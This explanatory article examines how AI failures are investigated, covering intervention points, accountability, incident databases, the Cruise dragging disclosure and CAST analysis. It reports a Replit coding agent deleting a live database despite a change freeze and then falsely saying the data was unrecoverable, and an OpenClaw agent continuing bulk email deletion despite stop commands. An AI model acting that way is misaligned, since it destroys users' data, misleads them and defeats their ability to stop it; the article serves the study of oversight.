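# Learning from AI failures: where people should be able to intervene, and who is accountable

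## What a failure case can show about intervention and accountability

Researchers, regulators and companies have begun to study AI failures the way safety investigators study accidents, to prevent more of them. They reconstruct what a system did, look for moments when a person could have changed the outcome, and ask who is accountable for it. Their cases include a fatal road accident, welfare debts that governments wrongly claimed from citizens, and software that deleted its users' data.

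In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's AI coding tool. The tool deleted the app's live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then produced a false message that the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin restored the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025) and announced changes to the product.

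The deletion had more than one cause. The tool issued a destructive command, but it could reach the live data only because Replit apps used a single database for testing and for real customers, according to SaaStr's own account. Lemkin could have stopped the deletion if the product had let him enforce his freeze, and Replit's engineers could have prevented it long before he started work by keeping test data separate from customer data. Who is accountable for the deletion is less clear than Masad's quick reply suggests.

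### Basic terms

A failure case is an event in which an automated system caused harm or nearly did, documented in enough detail to study how it happened. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Official and academic sources don't all define an AI "incident" the same way. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and they count both harmful events and near misses. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event with only potential harm a "hazard", whereas Wei and Heim use that word for a condition of the system that exists before any event. Anyone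 who compares counts from two sources has to check how each one defines these terms.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an account. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a letter promising a refund, an agent can pay the refund itself. Computer Weekly lists updating customer databases and processing payments among the tasks agents do without direct human intervention. Replit's coding tool is an agent in this sense.

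The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use and decides what it may do. The two are easy to tell apart when a hospital buys a diagnostic program, but they were harder to separate in Lemkin's case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Replit as both developer and deployer, with SaaStr and Lemkin among those harmed. The deployer label fits Replit because it determined which data the agent could reach. But Lemkin also did part of what a deployer does when he chose to build a live app with the agent and gave it instructions.

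An intervention point is a moment or place where a person could have changed the outcome, either in a system's operation or in the decisions that shaped the system. Those decisions matter as much as the operation. For example, Replit's decision to use one database was an intervention point, even though no agent was running at the time.

A checkpoint is a pause built into a system, where it must get a person's approval before continuing. Lemkin had told the agent to ask before it acted, but the agent could ignore an instruction typed into a chat, and according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and deleting a live database is plainly one.

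A stop path is a way for a person to halt a system that is already acting. People sometimes discover only in an emergency that they don't have the one they thought they had. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. When it began to delete messages in bulk, she repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she terminated the process. The agent received her commands as further input, so only terminating the process worked as a stop path.

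### Three arrangements of human oversight

Designers usually have a person approve each action before it happens, watch and interrupt when needed, or only review the results afterwards. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run under all three arrangements, so it is a convenient example. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default, in which the program asked the user for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. In principle, this let users intervene at every action. But *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. They were not necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The more telling figure, from the same post, is that users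 rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval. Users can see from a plan where the work is heading, which is often unclear from a single command.

In a related argument, Huang says that people express what they want as a task, the agent's permissions apply to individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log can therefore contain dozens of approvals but no sign that anyone approved the result.

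A person who watches an AI system and can interrupt it gives up the veto over each step in exchange for speed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study which found that experienced users tend to make this trade. They switch to automatic approval more often than beginners do, and they also interrupt more often during complex tasks. The most trusting users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. This arrangement prevents harm only if the person notices trouble in time and has a working way to stop the system. The operator of a self-driving test car, such as the Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, has the same role but only seconds to act.

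Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, relies on review after the fact for some of its research. Its agents work overnight and, by Anthropic's account, engineers receive finished code changes for review by morning. An engineer can still reject a bad change before it enters the product, but cannot prevent what the agent does while working, such as deleting a file. This arrangement therefore suits only work that people can undo, unless an automated safeguard blocks harmful actions while the agent runs.

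In Nuro's case, Anthropic's "auto mode" passes each action through a classifier, a second program that tries to block steps that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

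All of these arrangements can use the same model. They differ in their deployment configuration, meaning the permissions, checkpoints, displays and ways to stop the system that someone sets up when putting it to use. A case report that names the model but not the configuration omits most of what an investigator needs to find where a person could have intervened.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

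"Whose fault was it?" sounds like a single question, but people use it to ask about several different things.

Anything that contributes to a harm is a cause of it, including a worn part or a line of code. Blame requires a wrong, which usually means that a person knew of the danger, or should have known, and could have acted differently. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Lawmakers and courts sometimes place it on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

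Suppose the brakes of a delivery van fail and the van hits a pedestrian. The worn brakes caused the crash. The mechanic who signed the inspection form without looking at them is to blame. The garage that employs the mechanic is liable for the pedestrian's injuries, and the delivery company's safety manager has to explain to the transport regulator why nobody noticed that the garage was skipping inspections. If the inquiry stopped at the mechanic, the company's other vans would still depend on a garage that skips inspections.

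Cause, blame and liability are harder to separate in the Replit case. The agent's command and the shared database together caused the deletion. SaaStr criticises both the agent and the product, but then asks "Our fault?", because its team had never imagined that the test and live databases were the same. SFist (2025) reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund, but that was a commercial gesture and doesn't show what a court would have ordered.

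Masad explained himself publicly within days. Whether that counts as accountability depends on how strictly one reads the definition. He was replying to a customer's posts on X, and Fortune's report mentions no regulator or court that required an explanation or could check it. Customers could impose some consequence by leaving.

The agent also produced an apology, describing the deletion as "a catastrophic failure on my part", a phrase Fortune put in its headline. The apology should carry very little weight. Nobody can penalise a program or oblige it to account for itself, so the apology does not shift blame or accountability away from people. It is also poor evidence about the causes of the failure, because the same agent had just produced a false statement about whether the data could be recovered.

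Agents also tend to involve more parties. IMDA warns that this can diffuse accountability, since several actors may take part at different stages of an agent's life. It asks organisations to define responsibilities in advance, including those of outside vendors. Doing so helps when some party could have acted but it is hard to tell which. It helps less with a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

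### Why engineers study accidents, and what changes with AI

Engineers test aircraft and reactors before anyone uses them, but they still learn a great deal from accidents because tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in sufficiently complex systems are inevitable over time. Even if they are not inevitable, any failure that gets past the tests provides information about a weakness that other copies of the system may share.

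Commercial aviation is the usual model for learning from failures. Flight recorders preserve what happened before a crash. Airlines also monitor routine flights for departures from safety standards, so they can learn from disturbances that hurt nobody. Staff can report problems themselves through voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim count at least eight of these at the US Federal Aviation Administration, for pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers, air traffic controllers and others. Reports of near misses are especially useful because the people involved have survived and can describe what happened.

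This method of investigation only partly carries over to AI. An investigator who finds a cracked bolt can compare it with the bolt's specification. Most of what a machine-learning model does has no such specification, because developers train the model on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. *AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, pointed out that even designers may not know which factors drive a system's decisions. Investigators may therefore establish exactly what the system did but remain unsure why.

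Rotner and colleagues also noted that developers update data and models all the time. According to SaaStr, Masad announced an overhaul of the product within 72 hours of the deletion. That was good for Replit's customers, but it meant that an outsider trying to reproduce the failure months later would probably have been testing a different product.

A single AI system can also be in use in many different settings at once. Aircraft of one type share a design too, which is why regulators can ground a whole fleet, but they all do the same job. A general-purpose model may be in use in a law office, a hospital and a software company on the same afternoon, and Wei and Heim expect its harms to vary with the setting. A flaw in the model can reach all of these places, and so can a repair or a change in oversight. Replit, for example, committed to moving existing apps to separate databases without their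 owners having to do anything. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, that one decision replaced human approval with approval by a classifier in new sessions on three subscription plans, except for users who had chosen their own setting.

### Macrae's case for organisations that learn

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) argues that people will not reliably learn from AI failures unless organisations exist for that purpose. Carl Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, developed the argument from 48 public reports and documents on the Uber crash. He calls such failures "sociotechnical" because they arise from the technology together with the people, companies and rules around it. In his view, earlier work concentrated on ethical principles, liability and technical assurance, and paid little attention to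 the organisations needed for learning. He considers the matter urgent because companies develop some of these systems in public, including self-driving cars that learn on city streets and medical chatbots that their makers revise after real patients use them.

Macrae sets out seven components of what he calls a learning infrastructure. He says companies need to record minor disturbances as well as accidents, share safety data with competitors, and open both their decisions and their software to scrutiny. They also need risk specialists who can pause a company's activities, a power Uber's test staff lacked, and trained investigators who examine both the organisation and the machine. The last two components are formal safety management that states precisely which outcomes to avoid, and a working culture in which employees can raise concerns without fear of punishment.

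Macrae's most demanding proposal is to keep learning separate from punishment. People and companies hold back safety data when they expect it to hurt them. Macrae writes that aviation therefore strictly separates the two processes and forbids using data shared for safety improvement to punish those who shared it. He wants the same protection for AI investigations.

Macrae's argument from analogy is strong, but it has little direct evidence. It relies on one unusually well-documented crash and the practice of older industries. Macrae does not test whether AI companies with such an infrastructure have fewer accidents. Aviation also has licensed professionals and a regulator that can ground aircraft, whereas a person who builds an app with a coding agent over nine days has neither.

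Separating safety investigations from blame also has a drawback, because someone else must then establish who is accountable for the harm and needs their own evidence to do it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, say that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare because people will not volunteer information they expect to be fined for. They suggest that policymakers may need to build more than one system, such as a voluntary channel modeled on aviation's and a separate one through which citizens' reports could lead to regulatory audits.

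## How AI failures are recorded, and what the records leave out

Until such channels exist, people who study AI failures rely mostly on public databases, reports by official investigators, and what companies disclose about their own systems. The people who write these records have different evidence and different motives, and few of them set out to find when a person could have stepped in.

### Databases built from news reports

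The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. All three depend heavily on journalists. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's monitor tracks reports of harm in reputable media, while AIID and AIAAIC also take submissions from the public. AIID encourages submissions with a leaderboard of submitters.

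An entry in AIID or AIAAIC summarises a case and links to the press reports behind it. Readers can learn that someone publicly reported a failure, roughly when it happened and which product it concerned. They usually can't learn the cause, because neither the journalist nor the database's editor has seen the system's logs. Several articles may also rely on a single post by the person affected, so a long list of links doesn't mean that anyone checked the story independently.

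*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505 on 17 June 2026. The two databases overlap little. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and AIID had 16, but only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20%) were in both. Someone who used AIID alone would have missed 14 of them. The sample is small, and differences in how editors word titles could account for part of the gap. But a wider search by the same researchers also found little overlap, with only 29 duplicates among 979 records retrieved from the two databases.

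### What counts as an incident

The databases differ partly because their editors define incidents differently. AIID accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes near misses and doesn't require proof of harm. AIAAIC also includes events that only potentially cause harm, but requires that the event "becomes public". The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses.

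Suppose an engineer notices that a coding agent is about to delete a company's customer records and stops the agent in time. AIID could list this as an incident. AIAAIC could do so only if the event became public, and the OECD would call it a hazard. The case is unusually valuable for studying intervention because it shows how a person prevented the harm.

But a broad definition doesn't ensure that such cases are reported. The engineer's employer has little reason to publicise the event, and a journalist has little reason to write about records that are still there. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

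Incidents are also hard to count. If one flaw in a coding agent deletes the files of forty users, editors could record one incident or forty, and the field has no agreed rule. Researchers who use a stricter definition than the editors will get a different total. Wang and colleagues, for example, examined 950 candidate records about agents and discarded 52 because the agent had not caused any failure or harm.

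### Classifying causes and classifying harms

Once an event is in a database, editors can sort it by its cause or by the damage it did. To sort by cause, they can use the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to record the system's goal, such as face recognition; the technology behind it, such as a transformer neural network; and the technical cause of the failure, such as training data that did not match the conditions of use. They mark each label "known" or "potential" to show how confident they are in it.

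The AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Its categories of harm include physical health, financial loss and violations of human rights.

In the Replit case, an editor using the CSET framework could start from the news reports, because the customer could see that live data had been deleted. GMF would be harder to apply, because without the agent's logs an outsider could at best mark a technical cause as "potential". GMF's failure causes are also technical, so an editor would have no obvious way to record Replit's decision to use a single database.

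AIID hosts both schemes and others. Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in having several, since they help answer different questions. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a researcher cannot look up in AIID how many incidents had a given cause.

### The missing fields

A complete set of cause and harm labels would still not show where a person could have intervened. Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 agent incidents from the two databases, name five facts that neither AIID nor AIAAIC records:

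- the autonomy level, meaning how much the agent did between one point of human involvement and the next
- how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm
- whether a checkpoint existed
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm.

A database entry that says only that an agent deleted a folder of family photographs could describe several different situations. If the agent deleted the folder one step after the user's last message, an investigator would look at the wording of that message and ask why the agent did not request confirmation. If the deletion came three hundred steps later, while the user was asleep, the wording matters less than the decision to let the agent run unattended with permission to delete. If there was a backup, the user could still have repaired the damage afterwards.

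The fifth item needs a qualification, because AIID does name those harmed, as in its entry on the Replit deletion. But the names alone don't show whether those people were using the agent, and so had some chance to stop it, or had never dealt with it. Wang and colleagues found that the victims of highly autonomous agents often had no access to the agent that harmed them.

Adding five fields to a submission form would have limited benefit, because the people who fill it in rarely have the answers. When Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct autonomy from the linked reports, they could sort cases only into "low" and "high". An agent whose user approved a plan in advance and an agent whose user saw only a summary afterwards both went into the high group, although the first user could have stopped much more.

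The details are in the logs, which the developer or deployer holds. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that contributions to the databases are voluntary and therefore usually exclude sensitive material, such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). They want companies to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

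### Official investigators and company accounts

Some investigators can obtain evidence without a company's cooperation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents in aviation and other transport, including the 2018 Uber crash. Its staff examine vehicles and recorded data, interview witnesses and can subpoena evidence. The board then determines a probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone, and it does not decide who is legally liable. An NTSB report can establish the sequence of events, and the company decisions behind them, far more firmly than a news story can. But the board investigates only a small share of road crashes, and it does not investigate failures outside transport, such as a deleted database.

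For most failures, the company that built or ran the system has the best evidence, including the logs, the configuration and the staff who were on duty. But it may not notice everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company also has reasons to disclose only part of what it knows, as the self-driving taxi company Cruise did in October 2023.

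### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. According to Cruise, the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

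Much of what the public knows about the following days comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, including some who would brief officials that day. They also had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. The police found that the Nissan's driver, who had fled, was most at fault, so the story Cruise wanted to tell was true but incomplete.

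What people learned about the dragging depended on who they were.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Left out |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | A briefing on 3 October in which the video did not play to the end; the full video later that day | Not mentioned aloud; absent from the first two written reports |
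| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing on 3 October; most Cruise participants recalled the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the car's first stop | Not mentioned aloud |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | A phone call on 3 October; the full video on 19 October | Left out of the call |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video on 3 October, by Cruise employees' account | Discussed, by the same account |

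Cruise's staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions about it. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which version of the video the DMV saw. The law firm observed that the dispute hardly matters because nobody at the meeting told the DMV that the car had dragged a person.

The written reports left out the dragging for more ordinary reasons. On its form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and no reviewer raised it. For the ten-day update, he asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning there was no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought this answered both questions and reported that there were no updates.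 Cruise did not describe the second movement in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

Besides raising a question of candour, the omission removes the part of the crash in which someone at Cruise might have intervened. In the shortened version, the car brakes, hits a woman whom another driver has thrown into its path, and stops, which leaves little that anyone at Cruise could have done differently after the impact. In the full version, the car moves off again with the woman underneath. When officials asked on 16 October whether a remote assistant, who monitors cars from a distance, had been connected at that moment, Cruise said yes, but added that the assistant's input came only after the final stop. Anyone studying intervention would want to know whether the assistant could have stopped the car, but Quinn Emanuel did not examine this because the safety of the vehicles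 was outside its assignment. Only after Cruise had carried out mass layoffs did Quinn Emanuel learn about two remote operators who had apparently watched events unfold. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (quoted in Fortune, 2024). On the evidence it had, it did not find that anyone had set out to mislead officials. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the officials.

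In its November 2024 press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced an agreement in which Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The admission doesn't settle what each employee intended, because a company can have many reasons to accept such a charge, including the wish to avoid a trial. Still, anyone who relied only on the review that Cruise commissioned would have gotten a milder account. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for conducting and publishing that review.

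The penalties came from several directions:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The same day Cruise claimed in a blog post to have "proactively shared" the full video with regulators, a claim that the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called misleading.
- The commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Cruise had offered $75,000. The commission turned down calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).
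- Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, and to a criminal fine of $500,000 in its agreement with the prosecutors.

The fines total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more, since it then halted its driverless service and recalled its vehicles nationwide. Cruise also paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement, SFist reported.

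### Why a count of cases is not a failure rate

Counting the entries in a database of AI failures cannot show whether one kind of system fails more often than another, partly because the entries depend on what journalists choose to cover. Wang and colleagues warn that the public record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear.

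Calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of users or hours of use. Ten reported deletions would be alarming if a thousand people used the agent and much less so if ten million did, but AIID and AIAAIC record failures without recording hours of use. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies log the miles the cars drive. Cruise counted the October accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That figure comes from the company itself and gives only a rough estimate, because with a single event a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per 200 million miles to about one per 900,000. NHTSA later required Cruise to report its mileage regularly for each postal district, which gives the regulator a denominator.

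The databases also leave out successful oversight. When a Claude Code user rejects a plan after seeing that it would wipe a disk, no journalist hears about it. Collections of cases therefore consist largely of occasions when oversight was absent or failed. Readers can't tell from them how often people at the same checkpoints prevent harm, and might remove a checkpoint that works nine times out of ten.

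Cases can still show how a failure happens, and sometimes one case is enough. In the OpenClaw case, an agent treated a stop command as ordinary input. Other agents with the same design may do the same, and people can test them for it without knowing how often it happens.

Comparing incidents within a collection can provide some evidence. Highly autonomous agents were involved in 54 of the 60 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified as "no timely intervention", but in 5 of the 54 in which users became emotionally or cognitively dependent on a system. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common either problem is, but the difference is what we would expect if people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent does more between check-ins. They also searched a sample of 280 records that their method had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted their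 existing categories.

They acknowledge that changes in the products or in what journalists found newsworthy could explain part of the pattern, because their cases span 2016 to 2026 and the highly autonomous agents come mostly from the later years. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which the same model did the same task under different kinds of human oversight, but public databases rarely contain enough detail to identify such cases.

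## How investigators trace a failure to its causes

When investigators have logs and witnesses, they usually start with a timeline. Each entry gives a time, a person or device, and an action, such as "14:02, the agent sends a delete command". Investigators try to keep explanations out at this stage, because writing "the operator carelessly approved the command" would assume a cause that nobody has looked into yet.

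Investigators then ask whether the harm would still have happened without each event on the timeline. But a timeline contains only what somebody thought to include, and people can easily leave out a decision made two years earlier. Investigators therefore need a method for deciding where else to look.

### Why a chain of events often ends with a person

The simplest method is to arrange the events in a chain, with each one leading to the next. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of an exploding tank. Moisture gets into the tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal ruptures under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers can break this chain at any link, for instance with thicker metal or a barrier between the tank and the workers.

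This works well for a tank. When people are involved, investigators have to decide how far back to go. They can be tempted to stop at the last person who touched the system, because that person's action is close to the harm, easy to see, and seems to have a cheap remedy, such as retraining.

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) describes a minor collision in Las Vegas. A driverless shuttle bus stopped for a reversing delivery truck, but too close, and the truck scraped it. Police fined the truck driver on the spot. Investigators later learned that he had seen the shuttle and assumed that someone could stop it if necessary. The attendant on board could not quickly move the shuttle or sound its horn, because the operating company's policy was to lock the manual controls in a storage compartment during rides. The truck driver may still have been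 partly at fault, but fining him did not change that policy.

People were blaming accidents on worker error long before AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts an example from Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT. In seven years of the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains by hand. Railroad managers attributed this to worker error. The way the railroads had people do the job is a far more plausible explanation for so many casualties.

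### Fault trees and layered defences

A fault tree can show several causes at once. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down, asking what would have to happen to produce it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough. In the Replit case, "live database deleted" would sit above an AND gate that joins the agent's command and the shared database.

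Engineers can also use fault trees to calculate the probability of a failure. Suppose an agent issues a wrong delete command on one day in 100, and the access controls fail to block such a command one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at the AND gate and find that the database is lost on one day in 10,000. But if a single faulty update causes both failures, the figure could be as high as one day in 100.

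It is therefore risky to assume that failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut that system's power. Leveson and Thomas add that software and people don't fail at random as worn parts do, so a failure probability for either may mean little. They regard a fault tree as a set of joined event chains, with the same weakness as a single chain.

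The British psychologist James Reason gave accident investigators a different picture, often called the Swiss cheese model. An organisation has several layers of defence, such as design, training, supervision and alarms. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and may not notice for years. Replit's single database was a latent condition.

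The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which investigators use in aviation, builds on Reason's model. It sorts causes into four levels, shown here with examples from an imaginary bad landing:

- organisational influences, such as a budget that leaves the airline short of instructors
- unsafe supervision, such as a roster that pairs two inexperienced pilots
- preconditions for unsafe acts, such as fatigue or darkness
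- unsafe acts, such as misreading an instrument.

HFACS makes investigators look beyond the crew to their supervisors and organisation, and its shared categories let researchers compare many accidents. Macrae similarly used his SOTEC framework to sort the sources of risk in the Uber crash into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. But sorting causes does not explain how they interacted. An investigator can put fatigue on one level and a short-staffed roster on another without finding out why the manager who wrote the roster thought it was safe.

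### Leveson's alternative: accidents as failures of control

Leveson starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when nothing has broken. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors sent false signals. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so investigators looking for a broken part would have found none.

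Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a control problem. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It acts on something, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a "process model", which for a person means what they believe is going on. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits. Often one of them is acting sensibly on a false belief because the feedback that would have corrected it never arrived.

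Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. They illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

1. The controller does not act when it needs to. The brakes stay off during landing.
2. The controller acts when it should not. The brakes engage during a normal takeoff.
3. The controller takes a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes engage too long after touchdown.
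4. The controller stops too soon or continues too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so an analyst has to record the circumstances as well as the action. For example, an analyst who reports that an agent paid a refund has to add that the customer was not entitled to one, or readers can't tell that the payment was a mistake.

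### CAST, step by step

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the method for investigating accidents with this model. It has five steps:

1. Assemble the facts, and state the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety limit that failed.
2. Draw the control structure, which is the set of people, organisations and devices that constrain the system, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them.
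3. Ask of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did, what it knew or believed, what feedback it had, and why its action made sense at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or two controllers who each rely on the other.
5. Recommend changes.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and killed 49 people. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the analysis. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, but its crew took off in the dark from runway 26, which was too short, instead of runway 22.

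An event chain could easily end there, since the pilots made real mistakes. They did not check the runway's heading against their compass, and while taxiing they broke a rule against unnecessary conversation. Nelson asked why they believed they were on runway 22. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart still showed the old one. The two runways looked very similar from their position. The missing runway lights did not alarm them because they believed lights were out all over the airport. They were also short of sleep, and Comair had no procedure that required the compass check.

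Nelson then moved up the structure to find out why nobody had told the crew about the construction. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair left such local notices out of the crew's flight papers because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to include them. The air traffic controller responsible for the broadcast left some of them out.

The same controller cleared the flight for takeoff while it was waiting at the wrong runway. He was tired and doing two jobs, tower and radar. His superiors had given only verbal guidance that two people should share this work, and managers at the tower took it as a preference. Their requests for more staff had been ignored.

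The airport authority had passed its last three federal inspections and believed that compliance meant safety. It expected pilots to speak up if they were confused, but had not set up a channel for them to do so. Almost every organisation relied on the notice system to inform the crew, but none checked that it did. Disciplining the pilots would not have fixed any of these problems.

### CAST applied to an algorithm

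*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies CAST to a case from the AI Incident Database. A health system used a machine-learning model to score patients for a programme of extra care. The model enrolled patients above the 97th percentile automatically and referred those above the 55th to doctors for evaluation. Researchers later found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the care were not getting it.

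The technical cause was that engineers had trained the model to predict future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so their costs are low even when they are ill. An investigator who stopped at this cause would recommend training the model to predict something else, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and Walsh and Schulker do recommend this.

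They also examined the other controllers. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see, and the engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context. The doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias in their own decisions. None of these people received information about how the model's decisions affected different groups of patients, so Walsh and Schulker suggest publishing anonymised results. They also consider having the model only advise doctors, but warn that this would work only if the doctors did not share its bias.

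It is hard to say whether CAST finds more causes than older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that its counterpart, which engineers use before an accident, found every scenario that older techniques found and many more. But they are promoting the method, and a method can find more possible causes without finding the ones that matter. CAST also takes a lot of work and does not rank the causes it finds.

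### Tracing causes inside an AI agent

CAST treats an agent as one controller among several, but an investigator still has to find out why the agent did what it did. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this that borrows from HFACS and similar methods. It has three kinds of factors, each of which requires different evidence.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Evidence needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
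| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | The standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation and records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
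| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | The agent's written reasoning, and its recorded responses and actions |

Timestamps and the agent's reasoning, responses and actions can also help to test the other two kinds of factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it has a human-like mind. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), treat a subscription as a single payment (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out error-handling code (execution).

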